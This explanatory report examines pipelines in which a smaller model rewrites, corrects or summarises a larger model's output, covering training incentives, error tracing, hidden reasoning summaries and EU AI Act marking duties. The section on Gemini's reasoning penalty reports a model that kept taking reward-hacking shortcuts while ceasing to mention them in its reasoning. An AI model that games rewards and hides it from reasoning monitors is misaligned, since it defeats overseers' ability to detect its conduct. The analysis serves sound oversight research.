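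The maths results are steadier. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 3.5 points on 700 questions. A 70-billion-parameter corrector produced about the same gain after 15 rounds. This suggests that much of the ability came from the larger model, which could continue correctly after the corrector fixed a wrong step.

The larger model may also build on any mistake the rewriter introduces. If the rewriter changes a correct figure early in an unfinished answer, every later step may use the wrong number, whereas in a finished answer the rest of the reasoning would still fit the original figure.

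Correcting each sentence separately shortens the wait. The original Aligner took ten times as long to show its first token because it had to wait for the whole answer. However, the larger model has to continue a partly written answer, which not every commercial service allows.

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to single tokens. The larger model proposes several candidates for the next token, the small model weights them, and software picks one and sends it back to the larger model. A token's combined probability is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities for it.

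Suppose the larger model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "usually" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.32, so the pipeline writes "usually" about 73% of the time. The small model can't add a token that wasn't among the larger model's candidates. Both models need the same vocabulary. The software also needs the larger model's candidates before one is selected, so the method doesn't work on finished text from a chat website. The main tests used larger models of only 8 and 14 billion parameters.

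### Letting a tiny model start the answer

A small model can also influence a larger one by writing first. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for devices such as smartwatches. A model with 8 to 30 million parameters writes the first four to eight words of an answer, and a large model on a server continues from there. On a small test computer, the 28-million-parameter version produced four words in 55 milliseconds. A server alone might take 0.2 to 5 seconds to show its first word.

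The large model is prompted to continue the unfinished sentence, because it would otherwise tend to reply to the fragment, much as small rewriters sometimes answer the text they are supposed to edit. The user has already seen the opening, so if it is wrong, the large model can't delete it and has to correct it in what follows. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters had to do this for 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings.

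In Stream Aligner, the small model makes the final edit to each sentence, whereas here it writes the first eight words and the larger model corrects any mistakes as it continues. This division of labour is more natural when the larger model is more capable, but eight words can already state a conclusion, such as "Yes, you can safely take these two medicines."

Fifteen people each compared ten pairs of answers. In each pair, Qwen3 wrote one answer alone, and the other began with an eight-word opening from the tiny model. People didn't seem to have a clear preference: they preferred the joint answer in 28.0% of cases and Qwen3's in 22.7%, and called the rest ties. Cheng and colleagues point out that the joint answer was preferred or tied in 77.3% of cases, but the same was true of Qwen3's answer in 72.0%.

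It's less clear whether the opening changes the answer's substance. An AI judge scored joint answers for fluency, coherence, repetition and consistency of tone, but not for accuracy. Joint answers from the 28-million-parameter model and Qwen3 averaged 4.60 out of 5 with eight-word openings. A 0.6-billion-parameter model alone averaged 4.59, so these scores evidently don't measure much of what a large model adds.

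Asvin G. and Lindsey give a reason to expect the rewriting step to have some effect on the larger model. They found that chat models have usually settled on a topic before writing the first word. Asked to think of a food and describe it, a model tends to choose the same one each time. When they started the answer with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", Llama was less certain throughout the rest. This happened in all eight subjects they tested.

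Participants also preferred corrections that didn't stand out, ranking a natural change of direction first, a joke second, and an explicit "Correction:" last. That makes sense for small talk, but in the question about medicines, a hurried reader could miss a smooth change of direction and believe the incorrect first sentence.

### Telling the larger model about the rewriter

The larger model might write differently if its prompt says that another model will rewrite its answer. It might take less care with style, or repeat an important warning in case the rewriter drops one copy. If the prompt describes a filter, the model might avoid words likely to trigger it, even in harmless answers.

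The nearest evidence is about warning models of altered text, not about using a rewriter. Wang and colleagues told models beforehand that someone might have inserted words into their side of the conversation. The warning helped the models recognise and resist more insertions, but also led them to disown more of the text they had written themselves.

That experiment concerned words already in the conversation, whereas a rewriter will change words the larger model hasn't written yet. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would add warnings, write more carelessly or try to get around a filter. A developer who wants to mention the rewriter in the prompt would have to compare the model's raw outputs with and without that mention.

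Without such a sentence, the larger model has little evidence that a rewriter exists, and none when it writes its first answer. Later, it may see an earlier turn in an unfamiliar style, or a user may quote a phrase it never wrote. But models rarely comment on altered turns, and people often misquote things, so it could easily miss both clues.

### Training on rewritten text

Training can make the effect permanent. Ji and colleagues had a model answer a set of questions, used Aligner to correct the answers, and then trained the same model to prefer each corrected answer to the original. They ran this process three times.

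They did this with Alpaca2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and report that it became safer and more helpful in every round. The usual training method, without Aligner's corrections, made it more helpful but left its answers unsafe. Alpaca2 started with little safety training, so this is weak evidence about current assistants. It does show that a model can learn from corrections to its own answers, and would then write safer answers even without the corrector.

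The model can learn a corrector's faults in the same way. Kannike's plain-writing model, for example, learned to overuse ", which" from its teacher.

A company could also leave the raw outputs alone and compute the training reward from the displayed text. *Reward* is the score that training tries to increase. If R(z) is the reward for displayed text z, and θ stands for the larger model's weights, training would increase

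$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{rewriter}}(\cdot \mid y,x)}\,[R(z)]$$

This is the average reward over the larger model's possible raw outputs and their possible rewrites. It rewards the larger model for the rewriter's work.

Suppose a polite answer gets a reward of 1 and a rude one gets 0, and the rewriter makes 90% of rude answers polite. A rude raw output then gets 0.9 on average after rewriting, so the advantage of writing politely falls from 1 to 0.1. The better the rewriter is at removing rudeness, the less training pushes the larger model to stop producing it.

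The same reasoning applies to useful content. If the rewriter deleted every warning, the larger model would get no reward for including one. Any small penalty, such as one for long raw outputs, could then train it to omit them.

The rewriting step could change the larger model's behavior by accident when people rate answers. Someone with a rewriter in the browser gives a thumbs-up to the rewritten text, but the company records the rating for the raw output. If the company trains on such ratings, it rewards the larger model for sentences the user never read. One person's ratings would hardly matter among millions, but a rewriter built into a popular browser could affect many more ratings.

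### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

A training accident at Google shows how pressure on a model's text can change what the model writes without improving what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a test.

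Words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the model didn't take fewer shortcuts. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including a 26% rise in signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

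If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The associated words fell by 61%, so anyone who counted only those words would have thought the problem was going away.

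A company that trained a larger model on the quality of its displayed text might get a similar result. For example, if readers gave low ratings to answers that admitted to guessing, the model might learn to stop admitting it while guessing as often as before.

The analogy is weak. Google's case was a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. It didn't involve a rewriter, and it penalized the model's reasoning, not its answer. The training also changed the model's weights, which a rewriter on someone's laptop doesn't do.

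A rewriter could have the opposite effect. Google's penalty applied directly to the words the model wrote, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving those words out. If a rewriter removed every admission of guessing before anyone rated the answer, the larger model would get the same reward whether or not it admitted to guessing, so it would have no incentive to either hide or mention the guess in its raw output.

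## What can no longer be checked when only the rewritten text is shown?

Suppose the larger model's output includes a note that a figure is a guess, and the rewriter deletes the note. Someone who has only the rewritten text sees a confident sentence and can't tell whether the larger model guessed the figure or looked it up. They also can't tell which model made a mistake or set the tone.

### What published safety tests cover

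AI companies test their models under stated conditions, such as the model version and its safeguards. Their results, like the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged, don't cover a pipeline that someone else builds around the model.

Let f equal 1 if a text has a certain fault, such as a missing safety warning, and 0 if it doesn't. A test of the larger model estimates the first of these rates, but readers of the displayed text face the second:

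$$R_{\text{larger}} = \sum_{y} f(y)\,P_{\text{larger}}(y \mid x), \qquad R_{\text{pipeline}} = \sum_{z} f(z)\,P_{\text{pipeline}}(z \mid x)$$

If the larger model leaves out a needed warning in 1% of answers, and the rewriter deletes 5% of the warnings it receives and never adds any, the pipeline leaves out the warning in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.95% of answers, almost six times the published rate. A good safety corrector could lower the rate instead.

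Test results for the rewriter alone, such as chartreuse-verte's figures for fiction, don't help much with other kinds of text. A better test is to send questions through the whole pipeline and judge the displayed text.

If a pipeline omits a needed warning in 1% of answers, a developer who checks 300 independent answers has only about a 5% chance of finding no omissions, so finding none is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But the developer would have to repeat the test whenever the company updated the larger model or anyone changed the rewriter's prompt, weights or quantisation, and few people who install a rewriter at home are likely to do that.

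### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks how long they have to appeal against a parking fine, and the displayed answer is 28 days. They appeal on day 20 and find that the limit was 14 days. The error could have arisen in at least four ways.

| What the records contain | Where the mistake began |
|---|---|
| The raw output gives 14 days to appeal and 28 days to pay. | The rewriter merged the two deadlines. |
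| The raw output gives 28 days to appeal. The larger model had the full question and no earlier turns. | The larger model was wrong, and the rewriter repeated it faithfully. |
| The raw output gives 28 days. The conversation history contains an earlier answer in which the rewriter had changed 14 to 28. | The rewriter made the mistake one turn earlier, and the larger model built on it. |
| The raw output gives 28 days, which is right for another city. A local model had removed the city's name from the prompt for privacy. | The local model removed a detail that the larger model needed. |

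Comparing the raw output with the displayed text identifies only the first case. Telling the others apart requires the exact input the larger model received. A useful record therefore includes both texts, the prompts and conversation history each model received, and the versions and settings of both models.

If the larger model's original answer wasn't saved, asking the question again may not reproduce it, because the answer depends partly on chance and the company may have replaced the model since. The local rewriter's output is easier to reproduce, provided the user still has the same model file and settings and the rewriter always picks the most probable token.

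A 400-token answer takes up about 2 kilobytes, so storing 10,000 raw outputs and their rewrites would take about 40 MB, much less than most rewriter models. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the record would contain everything the user had asked about their health or money. Keeping it on the user's own machine and deleting old entries automatically would reduce that risk.

Checking a rewrite requires both the original and the rewritten text, but existing tools may keep only one of them. For example, claudish-to-english leaves its rewrites out of the saved conversation, so a user who acts on a faulty one may have no copy of it later. If that user complains to Anthropic, the company's records will contain the original, correct answer and not the faulty version the user read.

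### Companies' summaries of hidden reasoning

AI companies similarly show only a summary of a model's written reasoning, or none of it. Someone running a local rewriter can usually get the raw output back, but people outside the company can't get the raw reasoning.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that one model does the reasoning and a different model summarizes it. The guide doesn't name the summarizing model or give its size. No setting returns the raw reasoning, and Claude may refuse a request to write it out in its answer.

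OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe similar summaries. Both guides use models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4 as examples, so the details may differ for the newest models. The companies' chat apps may also have different settings.

| Company | Who writes the summary | When a developer receives one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A different, unnamed model | By default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and on request on newer ones |
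| OpenAI | The guide doesn't specify | On request, sometimes only after verifying the developer's organisation |
| Google | The guide doesn't specify | On request, in instalments if the answer is streaming |

Anthropic's stated reason for summarising is "preventing misuse". The guide doesn't define the misuse, but the label for the refusals, "reasoning_extraction", suggests the company is worried about people copying Claude's reasoning, perhaps to train other models. Leaving out the summary as well makes the answer start to appear sooner.

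A bad summary can affect Claude's later reasoning only through the user's next message. The developer's software sends back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with that message, and Anthropic confirms that the reasoning model never receives the summary. This is like keeping the raw output, rather than the rewrite, in the conversation history.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas but gives no measurement of how faithful they are, and neither do the descriptions of summaries in the other two guides. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, so a developer can at least find out how long it was. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were hidden reasoning.

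In another of OpenAI's examples, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the summary describes a plan to add "just a hint of that charm" to the answer, but the answer is a single plain sentence naming Paris. The plan may have been in the raw reasoning and later dropped, or it may have been introduced in the summary. A reader would need the raw reasoning to tell which happened.

Google advises developers to study the summaries when an answer isn't what they expected. This helps only if the summary includes the step that went wrong.

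Information can be lost at two points. The reasoning may leave out something the model did, which happened more often after Google accidentally penalized Gemini's reasoning. The summary may also leave out something the reasoning included. If a model's reasoning mentioned 80% of its guesses, and the summaries kept 70% of those mentions, users would learn of only 56% of the guesses. A summary that doesn't mention guessing would therefore be weak evidence that the model knew the answer. The company can still monitor the raw reasoning, but outside researchers have to rely on the company's account of it.

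### Whose character does the reader meet?

Someone asks for an opinion on a plan to open a café. The larger model replies, "I don't think this works. The rent is higher than the sales you're forecasting, though I could be wrong about how many people walk past." The rewriter turns this into "Lovely idea! Just keep an eye on the rent." The raw output contained a blunt objection and an admission of uncertainty, but a reader who sees only the rewrite will probably conclude that the assistant is a flatterer.

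A rewriter can also hide flattery. It might delete "What a brilliant plan!" but keep an overly optimistic sales forecast in the next sentence. The compliment was a clue that the answer leaned towards pleasing the user, and without it the reader may trust the forecast more.

Removing expressions of doubt, as Claude Haiku did in a student's essay, matters most because readers use them to decide what to check. A reader who never sees "I could be wrong about how many people walk past" has less reason to count them.

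A rewriter can also make two different assistants seem alike. Suppose readers rate the warmth of one assistant's raw outputs at 3 out of 10 and another's at 8, and the same rewriter brings both to 6. Someone who used both this way would think they had the same personality. If an update then changed the rewriter, both assistants would suddenly seem different, and the user might blame the companies that made them. The default instruction in the voice-assistant add-on ovos-ollama-dialog-transformer-plugin is to be sarcastic, so any assistant used with it would probably seem sarcastic.

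Summaries of reasoning raise the same problem. OpenAI's example is in the first person, with phrases like "I'm looking at", so it reads like the model's own thoughts. If it sounds thoughtful or eager, that tone may come from the summarizing.

### The case for letting readers edit

People skip pages, buy abridged novels and ask friends to explain contracts without needing the author's permission. A rewriter on someone's own laptop is much the same, since the user chose it and can turn it off. Some software also shows the original alongside the rewrite. Rewriting may lead to more careful reading, because someone who finds an assistant's style exhausting might otherwise skip much of the answer. It would also be odd to accept AI companies' summaries of their models' reasoning, which come without the original, but object to a tool that the reader controls.

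This is a strong argument for someone reading alone, but choosing a rewriter doesn't mean agreeing to every change it makes. A person who wants fewer stock phrases hasn't agreed to have a 14-day deadline dropped from the text, and can't notice the omission without the raw output. These tools would be easier to defend if they kept the original by default.

The argument is also weaker when other people read the result. If an employer installs a rewriter for its staff, or someone posts the rewritten text as "what Claude said", those readers didn't choose the rewriting and may not know about it. European law makes a roughly similar distinction between private and professional use.

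### What the rules on marking AI text require

Shortly after *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, Article 50 of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under the amended rules, companies had to mark the output of new systems from that date, but had until 2 December for systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That extra time has run out (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

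The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

A *provider* is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. If the system talks to people, the provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated or altered text in a form software can read, and make available a way to detect the mark. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for professional purposes. Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote or altered it, unless a person has properly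 reviewed it.

Rewriting can weaken text watermarks and make AI-text detection less reliable. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect with the right key. Anthropic marks Claude's text this way. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a detected mark means Claude was probably involved, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the 82 organisations that signed the marking section of a voluntary code of practice, GeekWire reports.

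Most readers can't yet check for Claude's watermark, even in the original text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is currently available only to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses.

#### Does a rewriter count as standard editing?

The Act exempts AI systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the text they receive. The Commission's explanations and examples suggest how this exemption applies to a second model in a pipeline.

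| What the second model does | Does its provider have to mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Passes the text on unchanged | Probably not, because it only reproduces existing content |
| Corrects spelling and grammar, or lightly polishes the style | No |
| Translates the text | No |
| Summarises the text | Yes |
| Paraphrases it in a way that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |

It is less clear whether the exemption for standard editing covers a rewriter that changes the style a great deal but keeps the meaning. The example of paraphrasing refers to changes in style, structure *and* meaning, so it may not cover such a rewriter. But the definition of standard editing excludes material changes that affect "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone may be enough to rule out the exemption. The European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment. Most rewriters that people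 use on assistants' answers are meant to change the style, so their providers would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

Even if the larger model's provider has already marked the raw output, the rewriter's provider may also have to mark the text it alters. Text that passes only between machines doesn't need a mark, so in a product that never shows the raw output, the mark has to be in the displayed text.

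#### Who is responsible?

Someone who rewrites an assistant's answers on their own laptop, for purely personal use, has no duties as a deployer, but this exemption doesn't cover whoever supplies the rewriter. The marking duty still applies to a complete system released under an open-source licence, but not to components such as a model by itself. A model file on Hugging Face is therefore probably exempt, while a writing app that includes the model probably isn't. An add-on that calls a model the user downloads separately is harder to classify.

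A company that modifies an existing AI system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. Anthropic tells businesses that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products.

A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exception no longer applies if a rewriter makes substantive changes after the editor approves the article. It also doesn't apply if a second AI system reviews and edits the article and a person then checks only the grammar. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it doesn't count as published.

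A mark identifies text as AI-generated or AI-altered, but it doesn't show what a rewriter changed. The European Commission says providers don't have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it was modified. A pipeline can therefore meet the duty to mark AI text without keeping the larger model's raw output.
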